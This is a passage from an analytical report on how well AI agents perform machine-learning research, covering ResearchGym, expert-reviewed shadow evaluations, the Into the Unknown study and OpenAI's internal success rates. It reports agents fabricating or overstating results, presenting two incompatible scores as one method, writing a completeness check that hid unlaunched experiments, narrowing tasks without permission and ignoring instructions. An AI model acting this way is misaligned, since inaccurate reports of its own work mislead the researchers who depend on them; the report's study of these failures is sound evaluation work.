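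The agent gave these ratings after it had finished and could review its errors and dead ends. They don't show whether an agent can predict failure before it uses a week of GPU time, which is probably harder. The best evidence on forecasts made during research comes from logs and is discouraging.

### ResearchGym: five research problems

*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) tested repeated runs on machine-learning research itself. Its five tasks are based on papers that three leading conferences, ICML, ICLR and ACL, singled out in 2025. Each task keeps the paper's data, evaluation scripts and the earlier methods used for comparison, but removes the paper's own method. The agent has to invent a method, test it and beat the earlier ones. The tasks contain 39 sub-tasks in total, usually the same problem on different datasets, and each task has one sub-task as its main target.

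In the main experiment, GPT-5 worked in a simple scaffold for up to 12 hours, with $10 of model use and one GPU. It could search the web, but the software blocked pages about the papers. Garikaparthi and colleagues ran each task three times. They then tested Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.2-Codex in Codex, with 24 hours and $20.

The table shows results on the main sub-tasks, divided by the result of the withheld human method, so a score of 1 matches the paper. The last column is calculated from the papers' results for the best earlier method, which the agents had from the start.

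| Task | GPT-5, average of 3 | GPT-5, best of 3 | Claude Code | Codex | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning new classes without forgetting old ones | 0.40 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Splitting materials-science text into units | 0.17 | 0.49 | no valid result | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Matching images with text | 0.63 | 0.96 | no valid result | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Explaining predictions from time series | 0.64 | 1.07 | no valid result | 0.17 | 0.96 |
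| Generating practice data for reinforcement learning | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Average | 0.39 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.62 | 0.95 |

GPT-5 beat the best earlier method in one of its 15 runs. On average it completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks, but a sub-task counted as complete if GPT-5 produced a valid score on it, even if its method was far worse than earlier ones.

The one successful run, on the time-series task, also beat the human method from an ICML Spotlight paper on one of two measures. The agent kept track of its results, made targeted changes and found a method that differed from the one in the paper. It scored 0.589 on the first measure, against 0.463 for the paper's method. On the second it scored 0.525, against 0.602 for the paper's method and 0.573 for the best earlier one. The 1.07 in the table is the average of a large win and a smaller loss. The result is still impressive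 for 12 hours of work, but a reviewer would ask about the second measure.

Claude Code and Codex completed more of the sub-tasks than GPT-5, at 43.2% and 62.6%, but neither clearly beat the earlier methods on any task. Codex produced a valid result on every task, but it scored only 0.17 on the one where GPT-5 had beaten the paper. The table gives only one result per task for each of these agents, so that low score could reflect either a weakness of Codex or a bad run. The table also doesn't show how much of the gain over GPT-5 came from the newer models, the scaffolds or the larger budgets.

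GPT-5's gains usually levelled off after about nine hours, and it spent most of the remaining time on retries and near-repeats of earlier experiments. Garikaparthi and colleagues gave the best run on each task another 12 hours and $10, but the results did not improve. They link the plateau to the growing record of the agent's work, which makes the agent lose track of what it has tried.

### Why the runs differ

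Some of the variation comes from chance in the model. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word, and software normally picks among them at random. Rabanser and colleagues turned off this random picking where they could, by always taking the most likely option, but outcomes still varied. They point to tiny rounding differences that depend on which other requests the server is processing at the time. If one of those differences changes a word in an early command, the agent may see different output and choose a different next step. Reasoning models don't let users turn off random picking, so it affects their runs too. Rabanser and colleagues warn that their scores may overstate the reliability of agents that perform best with some randomness.

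In ResearchGym, by contrast, the agents' ideas hardly varied. Garikaparthi and colleagues read more than 20 runs of the task on learning new classes, and every run used the same method under a different name. It added small trainable modules to the model and penalised changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier classes. The agents settled on an approach early, often one resembling the code they had received, and then adjusted details. GPT-5 averaged 31% accuracy on this task but reached 80% in its best run, so most of the difference must have come from how well each run carried out the idea.

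In a further experiment, Garikaparthi and colleagues gave the agent a short description of the paper's winning idea, but it still did not beat the earlier methods. On the reinforcement-learning task, the agent understood the idea and wrote a sensible plan, but its data generator never produced any data, and its final score was about 2% of the paper's. The description did help on the materials task, where the score rose to 0.83 from a previous best of 0.49.

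Small accidents can also ruin a long run when the agent misreads them. In one Claude Code run, the training crashed and its log stopped changing at 12:57 p.m. The agent checked the log at least six times that evening and noticed that the timestamp was stuck, but it decided the output was probably delayed and kept waiting. An agent can look far more capable in a run that avoids such a crash than in one that doesn't, even if it follows the same plan in both.

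The scaffold can make these accidents more likely. Garikaparthi and colleagues gave GPT-5 a tool for running several experiments at once, and its average score fell from 0.39 to 0.13. In one run, GPT-5 started three jobs, saw empty logs, assumed the jobs had failed and cancelled them after 52 minutes. Rabanser and colleagues used only one scaffold per benchmark, so their results don't show how much a different scaffold would change consistency.

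Agents rarely predict these problems. In the reinforcement-learning run with the hint, the agent wrote that "Returns should improve substantially" when returns were near zero. Later it described its pipeline as in a strong state when its average return was about 17, compared with 3,395 for the best earlier method. It made these claims after changing code or launching a job, without first testing whether the change had worked.

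### Running many copies

For some work, variation between runs matters little, because a company can run a hundred copies of an agent and keep the best result. In ResearchGym, an agent can call the scoring program, so it is easy to find the best of three runs. GPT-5's average score rises from 0.39 to 0.76 when only the best run on each task counts.

But 0.76 is well below the 0.95 that the earlier methods would have scored unchanged. If every run had a one in 15 chance of beating them, ten runs would have about a 50% chance of at least one win. However, the only win came on the time-series task, and all 12 runs on the other four tasks fell short. An agent with a 5% chance per run would fail 12 times in a row more than half the time. A hundred copies might therefore still produce a win on those tasks, unless every copy starts from the same inadequate idea and has no chance of winning.

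Outside a benchmark, someone also has to work out which run is sound. In the invented project on duplicate documents, suppose four agents run the comparison, and two report that removing duplicates helps while two report that it doesn't. With p = 0.5, there is a 94% chance that at least one of the four analyses is sound, but a researcher who picks one at random has only a 50% chance of picking a sound one. To do better, she has to check the code and logs of all four, which she had hoped to avoid.

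The agents' own confidence is a poor substitute. If a discrimination score of 0.76 carried over to runs of the same task, she could use their confidence to pick a good run over a bad one about three times in four. It probably wouldn't carry over, because part of the score comes from telling easy questions from hard ones, and all four agents have the same question.

A majority vote can work when the answers are short and the errors are independent. If each of five runs has a 70% chance of being right, the majority is right about 84% of the time. But copies of the same model often make the same mistake, as the repeated recipe in ResearchGym suggests. Their agreement would then make a wrong answer look more certain.

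Picking the best results can mislead. On the image-matching task, Claude Code tested one version of its method that found the right text for an image 79.0% of the time but the right image for a text only 0.1% of the time. A second version did the reverse, finding the right image for a text 79.26% of the time. The agent reported the two high scores as if a single method had achieved both, and Garikaparthi and colleagues threw the result out.

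## Open-ended research judged by experts

Open-ended research has no score that a program can check, so an expert has to judge it. Some developers of research agents have used peer review at academic conferences for this. In blind review, several researchers who don't know who wrote a paper read it and recommend accepting or rejecting it. Reviewers who don't know that an agent wrote a paper can't judge it more harshly or leniently for that reason.

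### Papers sent to blind peer review

Sakana AI submitted three manuscripts by its AI Scientist-v2 to an ICLR 2025 workshop. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and Sakana withdrew it under a prior agreement. Intology reported that its system Zochi had a paper accepted to the main proceedings of ACL 2025, a leading conference on language processing. This is a harder test, because workshops usually have a lower bar than the conferences that host them. Kirgis and colleagues, who describe both cases, say in one place that people only helped prepare the Zochi manuscript, and in another that people also took part in the internal review and the reply to reviewers.

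These results show that an agent can write a paper that reviewers accept, but they are much weaker evidence of how often it can do so, partly because reviewers' decisions are so noisy. In 2014 and 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS sent some papers to two separate committees. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated. These figures are compatible. If each committee accepts 25 of the same 100 papers, and 12 papers are on both lists, the committees disagree about only 26 papers, but each rejects 13 of the 25 that the other accepted.

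A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the accepted ones. If a weak paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 20 of them has an 88% chance of at least one acceptance. Writing another paper with an agent costs little, so a single acceptance is weak evidence unless the developer also discloses the rejections.

Agents4Science, a conference held in October 2025 for papers that AI had mostly written, published its failures. According to Smithsonian magazine's *A New Conference Presented Scientific Papers Written and Reviewed by A.I*, it received 315 submissions. AI reviewers cut these to 80, and human reviewers then helped the organisers choose 48, or about 15% of the submissions. People could contribute to the papers as long as the AI did enough to count as the lead author, so the 15% isn't the success rate of an unsupervised agent.

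Reviewers may also miss false results. NeurIPS asks them to examine a paper's main arguments but not to verify every line. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and his colleagues tested two research agents, AI Scientist-v2 and Agent Laboratory, and found that both had fabricated results when experiments went badly, and had run an experiment several times and reported only the best outcome. According to NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers*, Shah said this took "a lot of sleuthing" to uncover. A conference reviewer with a few hours per paper would be unlikely to find such problems.

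### Two unpublished papers

Kirgis and colleagues designed their shadow evaluations to get a more careful judgement than this. The questions came from two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, and the papers' authors wrote out the questions without hinting at a promising approach. The same authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions. They had spent months on the questions, so they could tell which of the agents' choices made sense.

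One question, from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was about language models' "personas", which are stable patterns of behaviour such as being formal or cautious. The agent had to find out whether it could break these patterns into separate traits, measure them and control them by changing the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training). It also had to test whether changing a trait affected a behaviour it hadn't trained directly.

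The other question, from researchers at the University of Toronto and their collaborators, was about distribution shift in models for tabular data. These models, such as TabPFN, take a table of labelled examples and predict the missing labels for new rows without further training. The agent had to build an alarm that goes off when new data makes the model less accurate, without access to the correct labels. The alarm also had to stay off for harmless changes and rely on something specific to this kind of model.

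Both agents used Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw. Each had $3,000 for model use, a separate budget for GPUs and access to the web. Kirgis and colleagues extended the original five-day deadline to six days because both agents had submitted drafts that their own reviewer rated "Weak Reject" and had listed further experiments they would run with more time.

Before the runs, Kirgis and colleagues surveyed 12 of their collaborators. Their median estimate was a 30% chance that the original authors would rate an agent's paper a weak accept or better. The authors rejected both papers clearly:

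| Measure | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 | 1 |
| Reviewer's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

David Africa, who reviewed the Personas paper, objected that the agent had hand-picked the five traits and that its way of measuring them might be circular. The agent trained a model on text typical of a trait, then measured the trait by counting words typical of it. A model that had only learned the vocabulary would score well.

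In the TabPFN paper, the agent tried several signals from inside the model, found that none beat simpler methods, and concluded that no such signal could. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The agent also proposed a simpler alarm, which Nguyen found to be essentially a method from earlier papers. The alarm scored 0.76 on artificial shifts but only 0.60 on real ones, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

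The literature reviews impressed both reviewers, who said the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. The Personas agent also produced a result that Africa thought significant. Earlier work had found that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it behave badly much more widely. The agent found that training only on the style of such answers did not have this effect.

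The agents handled the engineering much better than the collaborators had predicted. They ran hundreds of experiments, managed rented GPUs and compiled complete papers without human help, although nine of the 11 collaborators who answered the question had expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't resolve. When four rented machines kept crashing and restarting, the TabPFN agent traced the problem to a missing system folder and fixed it. People had to fix only one problem, a bug in OpenClaw that crashed the agents' sessions. After the experiments, Kirgis and colleagues also asked both agents to rewrite their papers because the originals were too hard to understand.

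In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, a similar agent using the older Claude Opus 4.6 built and released an iPhone app on its own. Building an app can take as much engineering as these two papers did, but a developer can run an app to see whether it works.

### How the agents went wrong

Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' logs and identified five recurring failures, including poor judgement about how much evidence a publishable paper needs. The Personas agent planned a 42-hour exploration comparing three methods, but it dropped two of them after the first gave some basic positive results, and ended the exploration after five hours. The TabPFN agent tested its ideas mostly on artificial shifts and used data with real shifts only in its final experiments. In a separate experiment, the AI Village project had agents post-train a model and also found that poor choice of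 data was a main cause of failure.

The agents were also uncreative when an experiment or a reviewer exposed a weakness. They mostly narrowed their claims and added caveats, where a researcher might redesign the experiment or look at the question differently. Africa observed that the Personas agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". The agent's own reviewer complained that the paper contained 40 lines of hedging against objections from imaginary reviewers. Kirgis and colleagues disagree about whether the agents' problem was a lack of creativity, and some blame faulty reasoning or an inability to let go of an early belief.

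The agents also failed to go back and start again. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours. With more than 100 hours left, it committed to a paper reporting that the approaches don't work, and never tried a new one. It routinely used subagents for other jobs, and could have started one that knew nothing about the failed attempts. The experiment's design may have encouraged this, because the agents had to submit a paper and couldn't report that they had no answer, but most researchers with four days left would have kept looking.

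The agents also managed their resources badly. According to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, they spent only $1,130 and $1,235 of their $3,000 on model use. They could check their remaining money and time at any time, and their instructions encouraged them to use the rest. One agent still declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. An agent can revise a paper hundreds of times in a few hours, but Kirgis and colleagues suspect that agents misjudge how much they can do in an hour because they learn from text by people, who work far more slowly.

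The fifth failure was forgetting instructions. In trial runs, agents had settled on an approach too early, so Kirgis and colleagues told the agents to explore for 48 hours before starting to write, unless a subagent judged that they had explored enough. The agents acknowledged these rules and later ignored them. Each agent also had one paid credit for refine.ink, the best AI reviewing tool available to it, but only one used it. Both papers ran onto a tenth page when the limit was nine, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review. The agents probably forgot instructions partly because the record of a six-day project is too long for a model to read at once, so the scaffold has to replace older parts with summaries, which can omit instructions.

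To see whether a different model and scaffold would do better, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN question using GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, with a reasoning setting called Ultra that coordinates several agents. Whenever the agent stopped early, the software had another copy of the model review the paper, then had the agent continue with that review. This agent also ran experiments that were too small and made no original contribution. It did better in finding and using a dataset with a real shift, but it made the opposite budgeting mistake. It spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, leaving only a few hundred dollars for writing the paper. Kirgis and colleagues did not report a score from the original authors for this run.

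### Agents that ignored their own reviewers

OpenClaw's referee subagent rejected the papers in every round of revision and often made the same criticisms as the human experts. It noted that the Personas agent had hand-picked its traits, and asked how counting words from a fixed list could measure a trait rather than a topic. It objected that the failure of six hand-designed statistics in the TabPFN paper did not prove that the approach had no advantage, which is nearly Nguyen's main complaint.

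The agents received this criticism but did not change direction. One reason is that the referee listed serious problems alongside many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. The agents also relied too much on the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, the most lenient of the three outside AI reviewing tools, which recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents cited that recommendation in their final reports, although the other two tools had been far more critical.

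Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI reviews could help train better research agents, because a model that reliably recognises bad research could supply the reward in reinforcement learning. But both papers were bad, and a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record, so it is not known whether the AI reviewer can tell good research from bad. It was also too generous, mostly giving "Weak Reject" to papers that the experts scored 1 and 2 out of 6.

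### How far two rejections go

An agent that could write an acceptable paper on half of all such questions would still fail on both questions a quarter of the time. Neither paper scored close to acceptance, so luck is a less likely explanation than that calculation suggests. The failures were also similar across all five runs, which included two earlier trials with the model's reasoning turned off. But two questions can't represent machine-learning research, and both required more originality than much of it does. Agents might do better on a modest extension of an existing method.

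The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Africa wrote, in a side comment he said he would leave out of a real review, that the agent's paper missed the point of his own. That could be a fair criticism or a preference for his own approach. Most of his other objections don't depend on such a preference. For example, the Personas paper had no charts of results in its main text, while the original paper had 15 figures.

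Two members of the Kirgis team say in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that they are known for their position in the debate about self-improving AI, and that this could influence their research. Their paper describes the position as doubt that runaway self-improvement will soon produce superintelligence. The team recruited collaborators with other opinions and released the reviews, along with the logs for the paper that is now public, so that others can check the team's interpretation.

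The agents may also have failed because of the scaffold rather than the model. One reader of AI as Normal Technology argued that keeping to a goal, budgeting time and deciding when work is good enough are properties of the whole system. The researchers replied that Codex had failed in similar ways. They had also asked Claude Fable 5 to improve OpenClaw using the logs of their trial runs, but it made sweeping changes based on single examples and did not fix the main problems. These results make a quick fix less likely. However, three of the 12 collaborators surveyed said a stronger scaffold could rescue a failed run, and eight said maybe. Testing two scaffolds is not enough to rule out that possibility.

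All the runs used models from one generation. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Fable 5 itself on the questions, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in AI research. They plan further shadow evaluations with newer models.

### Following a scientist's directions

A larger study includes some of those newer models and does not require the agents to choose a research direction. For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked scientists, nearly all current or former staff of US national laboratories, to propose unpublished follow-ups to their own papers. Three of the 15 problems are in scientific machine learning, and the others are in fields such as plasma physics, quantum computing and materials science. All need only a computer. About half are exploratory, such as finding where a method breaks down, and have no single number to improve.

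Each scientist also specified the conditions a successful follow-up had to meet. An AI model turned these into a detailed task description and a rubric, which the scientists corrected with 112 edits. The agent could see all the conditions in advance. It also received the original paper, code and data, had no time limit, and could be restarted up to five times if its submission was incomplete.

Lee and colleagues checked whether each submission was honest, complete and good enough for the scientist. The integrity check included whether the numbers in the paper matched the logs and whether the code did what the paper described. A submission was valid only if it met every condition in all three areas. Nine agents each attempted the 15 problems. None of the 135 submissions was valid, and only 21 passed the integrity check.

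These are the results for the six models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The third column shows how many submissions claimed work the agent had not done, and the last column shows how many met at least 90% of the scientist's success conditions.

| Model | Passed integrity check (of 15) | False claims of completed work (of 15) | Share of all direction-specific conditions met | Nearly met the scientist's bar (of 15) |
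|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 60% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 11 | 67% | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 9 | 71% | 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 4 | 75% | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 2 | 80% | 3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 1 | 84% | 4 |

Strict scoring partly explains why no submission was valid. An agent with an independent 84% chance of meeting each of 20 conditions would meet all of them only about 3% of the time. Lee and colleagues also found that 128 submissions failed partly because they lacked adequate files or records, such as a plan timestamped before the tests or a log for each training run. A scientist might forgive that, but 120 submissions did not follow the required method or protocol, and 83 missed the scientific targets.

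The strict score does not reflect how quickly the models are improving. Claude Opus 4.8, the model in the main shadow evaluations, failed the integrity check on every problem, while GPT-6 Astra passed it on 11. An agent whose papers are usually honest is much more useful to a research group, even if the research falls short, because the group can build on the parts that worked.

Opus 4.8's record here is hard to reconcile with the shadow evaluations, in which Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. The scaffold may explain part of the difference. In OpenClaw, the main agent was told to double-check its subagents, and it caught five cases in which they had invented or misrepresented results. The integrity check also counts any mismatch between paper and code, which can come from carelessness. But nine of the 15 submissions claimed work that Opus 4.8 had not done, so two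 honest papers are not enough to conclude that it reports its work reliably.

Lee and colleagues also read the logs of 64 submissions and found failures much like those in the shadow evaluations. In 58, the agent was too lenient when checking its own work. In 34, it noticed a problem but didn't go back to fix it, and in 21 it reduced the scope of the task without permission.

Claude Fable 5 made a mistake of the lenient kind. It planned to test four families of methods at two sizes, but the program it wrote to launch the experiments left out one of the sizes. It then wrote a second program that compared the finished runs with the launcher's list instead of the original plan. The check showed 41 of 41 runs complete, though the agent had never started four of the planned experiments. A researcher who looked only at that output would have had no reason to doubt it.

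GPT-5.6 Sol's error was easier to see. Its method beat the baseline when trained on 80% of the data but did worse than the baseline when trained on all the data. It also did worse on all three additional materials. After many attempts at improvement, the agent acknowledged that it had missed its targets and wrote the paper anyway. Writing up a negative result can be good science, but the scientist had asked for a better method and the agent had no time limit. Stopping early was probably not the main problem, since the same agent's longer runs did not score noticeably higher than its shorter ones.

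Lee and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra, which was also the top-scoring contestant, to grade the submissions, so the scientists' judgement affected the grades mainly through the conditions they set. To check the grader, Lee and colleagues gave the scientists anonymous papers by Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The grader agreed with all 41 of the scientists' criticisms about whether a paper had achieved its goal. The rubrics covered fewer of the criticisms about scientific quality and impact, and the grader agreed with about two-thirds of the ones they covered.

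This check shows that the grader can recognise a failed paper, but it doesn't show whether the grader favours its own work, because none of the papers came from GPT-6 Astra. The top score could therefore be somewhat too high. The finding that no submission was valid is much more reliable, since favouritism would have made a pass more likely.

One scientist complained that a materials science paper summarised earlier work without explaining how that work had motivated the new method, but the grader gave the paper full marks on this point because it compared its method with several earlier ones. Both the grader and the agents seem weak at deciding whether a comparison supports an argument, which is also part of choosing a good research direction.

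### Questions the agents chose

Agents have also worked with even less direction, though AI reviewers rather than experts judged the results. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes five papers on questions an AI chose itself and reports 20 reviews of them by two models from other companies. Gemini 4 Argon gave the papers an average of 5.4 out of 10 and considered all of them good enough for a workshop. Muse Wonder gave them an average of 4.1 and said in every review that the paper did not belong at a main conference. Both models scored the papers higher for correctness than for novelty, and in 19 of the 20 reviews, they called the main answer partly predictable from the design of the study.

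The same pattern appeared on a much larger scale between August and November 2026, when nearly 1,000 agents from 35 laboratories published 936 studies on alphaXiv, a website for discussing research papers. People chose the broad themes and provided the computing budgets, while the agents chose the hypotheses and experiments. According to Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work*, 20% of the agents' studies introduced a new method, concept or problem, compared with 89% of recent papers by people. Without human direction, the agents tended to study small models and minor variations on existing benchmarks.

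In a blind comparison, AI judges scored 202 of the agents' papers and similar papers by people. According to a Russian news report, *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026), the agents' papers averaged 9.02 out of 10 for experimental rigour, and people's papers averaged 7.00. For novelty, the agents' papers averaged 7.05 and people's papers averaged 7.45.

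The high score for rigour is compatible with *Into the Unknown*, where most submissions failed an integrity check, because the two studies examined different things. Lee and colleagues' grader could compare each paper with its code and logs. The alphaXiv ratings were based on the text of the papers, and an agent can describe a careful experiment without having run it properly. One of the laboratories on alphaXiv started a journal whose AI reviewers reran the code and data behind each paper, and they caught errors that reviewers who read only the text had missed.

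## Agents at work inside OpenAI and Anthropic

Researchers at AI companies give agents jobs whose results they need for their own next piece of work, so they often find out whether the results hold up, and nobody has to invent a task or find a reviewer. OpenAI published figures on this kind of work on 6 September and 18 November 2026. Anthropic has published less, but it let METR examine its internal data between August and October.

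### An automated research intern

In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't include a success rate, so a system that usually fails at such tasks could still qualify.

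In the same report, agents' success rates generally rose between January and July for tasks of several lengths. But in the last six months of data, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An intervention could be a one-line clarification or an afternoon of debugging, and this share doesn't show which was more common.

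Researchers at OpenAI also seem to be asking colleagues for help less often. Several teams held office hours for colleagues whose experiments had broken, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main internal support channels fell too, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that has picked up the traffic. This is good evidence that researchers find agents useful for troubleshooting, because nobody was trying to impress an evaluator. It is weaker evidence that the agents' answers are right, since researchers might also switch to agents if their answers were slightly worse than a colleague's but came at once.

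Experiments per active experimenter reached their highest level in August, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown. High-level planning was still a tiny part of what the agents wrote. In Epoch AI's terms, researchers were handing much of Build and Run to agents and keeping Decide for themselves.

### Success rates by length of task

The November report counts only tasks that agents completed on their own. The first two rows of this table are OpenAI's estimates, and the last two are calculated from them.

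| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 h 13 min |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The calculation uses METR's formula and treats every task as if it were in the middle of its band, at about 2.8 or 5.7 hours. In October, success fell only from 46% to 35% when task length doubled, so tasks have to be much shorter before the agent succeeds 80% of the time.

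The implied 50% horizon grew about 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling every five months, which is a little slower than recent estimates for benchmarks. The 80% horizon barely changed, but this result is very uncertain because it comes from extending a curve through two points. The October 80% horizon would be about 24 minutes if the figure for longer tasks were 33% instead of 35%, and about 10 minutes if it were 37%. The March value is just as sensitive, so these estimates are too uncertain to show whether the 80% horizon grew.

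Extending the curve to the intern's harder tasks gives an agent in October about a 17% chance of finishing a three-day job without help. This is compatible with OpenAI's definition, which allows for human direction, but few research managers would leave a human intern unsupervised with that chance of success.

The September and November figures are consistent if many of the failures in the table were tasks that succeeded with some help. If people had to step in on half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in March, the 13% that agents did alone would imply a total success rate of about 26%. This estimate is rough because OpenAI changed its method between the reports. The higher figure is the relevant one for a researcher who is available to help the agent.

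### Which jobs agents can do alone

The rates vary widely around the average, depending on the kind of work. Most of the figures below come from OpenAI. The rates for technical questions and for building environments come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report. Those for communication, analysis and research infrastructure cover August to October and come from TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

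| Kind of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

Inference and serving code runs a finished model for its users. A mistake in it can slow down a whole service or change the model's answers. New code also has to work with a large existing system, so the agent needs to know a great deal that isn't in the request. In *Singularity-Bench*, agents' serving engines were also inconsistent in quality, even though the agents built them from scratch.

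An agent monitoring a training run watches the logs and reports if something goes wrong. A high success rate could mean less for this job than for others, because there may usually be nothing to report. If a run fails on one night in five, an agent that reports every morning that all is well will be right 80% of the time. Nothing suggests that OpenAI's agents do this, but a researcher would want to know what share of the real failures they caught. In ResearchGym, Claude Code mistook a crash for delayed output.

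Agents succeed much less often at launching a run than at monitoring one, although both jobs belong to the same phase of research. To launch a run, an agent has to choose the settings, find the right version of the code and data, and get machines to run it on. Any of these steps can go wrong without an error message. Task length may also explain some of the gap, if a typical monitoring job would take a person less time than a typical launch.

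In the invented project on duplicate documents, the agent would have to launch the two training runs, monitor them and analyse the results. If each step succeeded at the rate in the table, independently of the others, the agent would complete all three unaided about 16% of the time. Failures probably cluster in the same difficult projects, which would make the true figure higher, but an agent will usually complete a series of steps less often than it completes the hardest step alone.

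OpenAI's researchers describe similar limits, according to TechRadar. They say agents still struggle with research judgement, software quality and planning experiments, and that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take a lot of effort to correct. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) quotes researchers complaining about "AI slop", low-quality output that needs close review before anyone scales it up.

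OpenAI also asked its researchers where the main ideas behind two recent models had come from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, pre-training researchers credited people with every central idea they named. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 18 November, some of them said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named for both models.

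These accounts rely on memory, and people may overrate their own part in a conversation. But the pre-training researchers had a reason to claim the ideas as their own, and some credited the AI instead, which makes their account fairly believable. One researcher thought people were still better at judging which ideas deserve attention, but had no confidence that this would last.

### How OpenAI counts a success

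In OpenAI's September method, an AI agent classifies whether each task succeeded. OpenAI drops tasks whose outcome is uncertain and groups the rest by an estimate of how long they would take a person. The researchers decide which tasks to give an agent. Each of these choices could push the figures up or down.

The classifier could count a task as a success because the agent confidently reported finishing it, which would raise the measured success rate. An error that a colleague finds a week later when trying to use the code may not show up in the session. The classifier could also count a task as a failure when the researcher dropped it because her priorities had changed. Wrongly trusting the agent's report is probably the more common mistake, because agents often overstate their success, as they did in RECLAIM.

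The effect of dropping uncertain cases depends on how many there are. If 40 of 100 tasks succeed, 40 fail and 20 are uncertain, the published rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40%, if all the uncertain ones failed, to 60%, if they all succeeded. Some researchers will have taken a good result and moved on without comment, which can look the same in the log as giving up and doing the job themselves. Tasks with a clear outcome may also be easier, because they tend to have a clearer goal.

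EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) points out that the time bands are estimates of human effort. No one does the tasks by hand to check how long they take. If the estimate for an easy task is too long, the task lands in a longer band and raises that band's success rate. If an agent's long struggle makes a task look harder than it is, more failures end up in the longer bands and lower their success rates.

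Researchers' choice of what to delegate probably has the largest effect on the success rate. They learn which jobs agents can't do and stop delegating them, so the success rate on delegated work should be higher than on all research work. They also change what they delegate as agents improve, which OpenAI warns may explain part of the rise since March.

The average success rate can rise without agents getting better at anything if the mix of jobs changes. For example, if half the jobs are monitoring, with a 79% success rate, and half are serving code, at 25%, the average is 52%. If monitoring grows to three-quarters of the jobs, the average rises to about 66%. There is some sign of such a shift. According to OpenAI's September report, monitoring runs and technical help, which have two of the highest success rates, were among the uses that grew most between January and August.

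A change in the mix of tasks is unlikely to explain the whole increase. If the agents hadn't improved, monitoring would have to grow from none of the work to nearly half of it to double an average success rate of 25%. OpenAI also found that researchers were giving agents longer and more high-level tasks, which would tend to lower the success rate and hide some of the agents' improvement.

Counting only unaided successes lowers the measured success rate when a researcher corrects a mistake that the agent would later have noticed on its own. METR's tests let the agent continue after a mistake.

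The published rates probably overestimate how well agents would do on all of OpenAI's research, since researchers don't give them the jobs they expect to go badly. The rates may underestimate what the models could do with complete instructions and no interruptions.

### Nine minutes at Google and sixteen at OpenAI

METR's benchmark gives much longer horizons. Even Claude Mythos Preview, an older model than those OpenAI's researchers were using in October, has an 80% horizon of three to four hours. Ramez Naam first examined OpenAI's September chart in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, a guest post on the blog Noahpinion. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, another post on the blog, summarises his view that AI can automate only short chunks of research and that progress shows no sign of speeding up. Naam calculated that the loop in which AI improves AI would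 need to be roughly five to ten times stronger to keep itself going. He added that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he might be doing the same.

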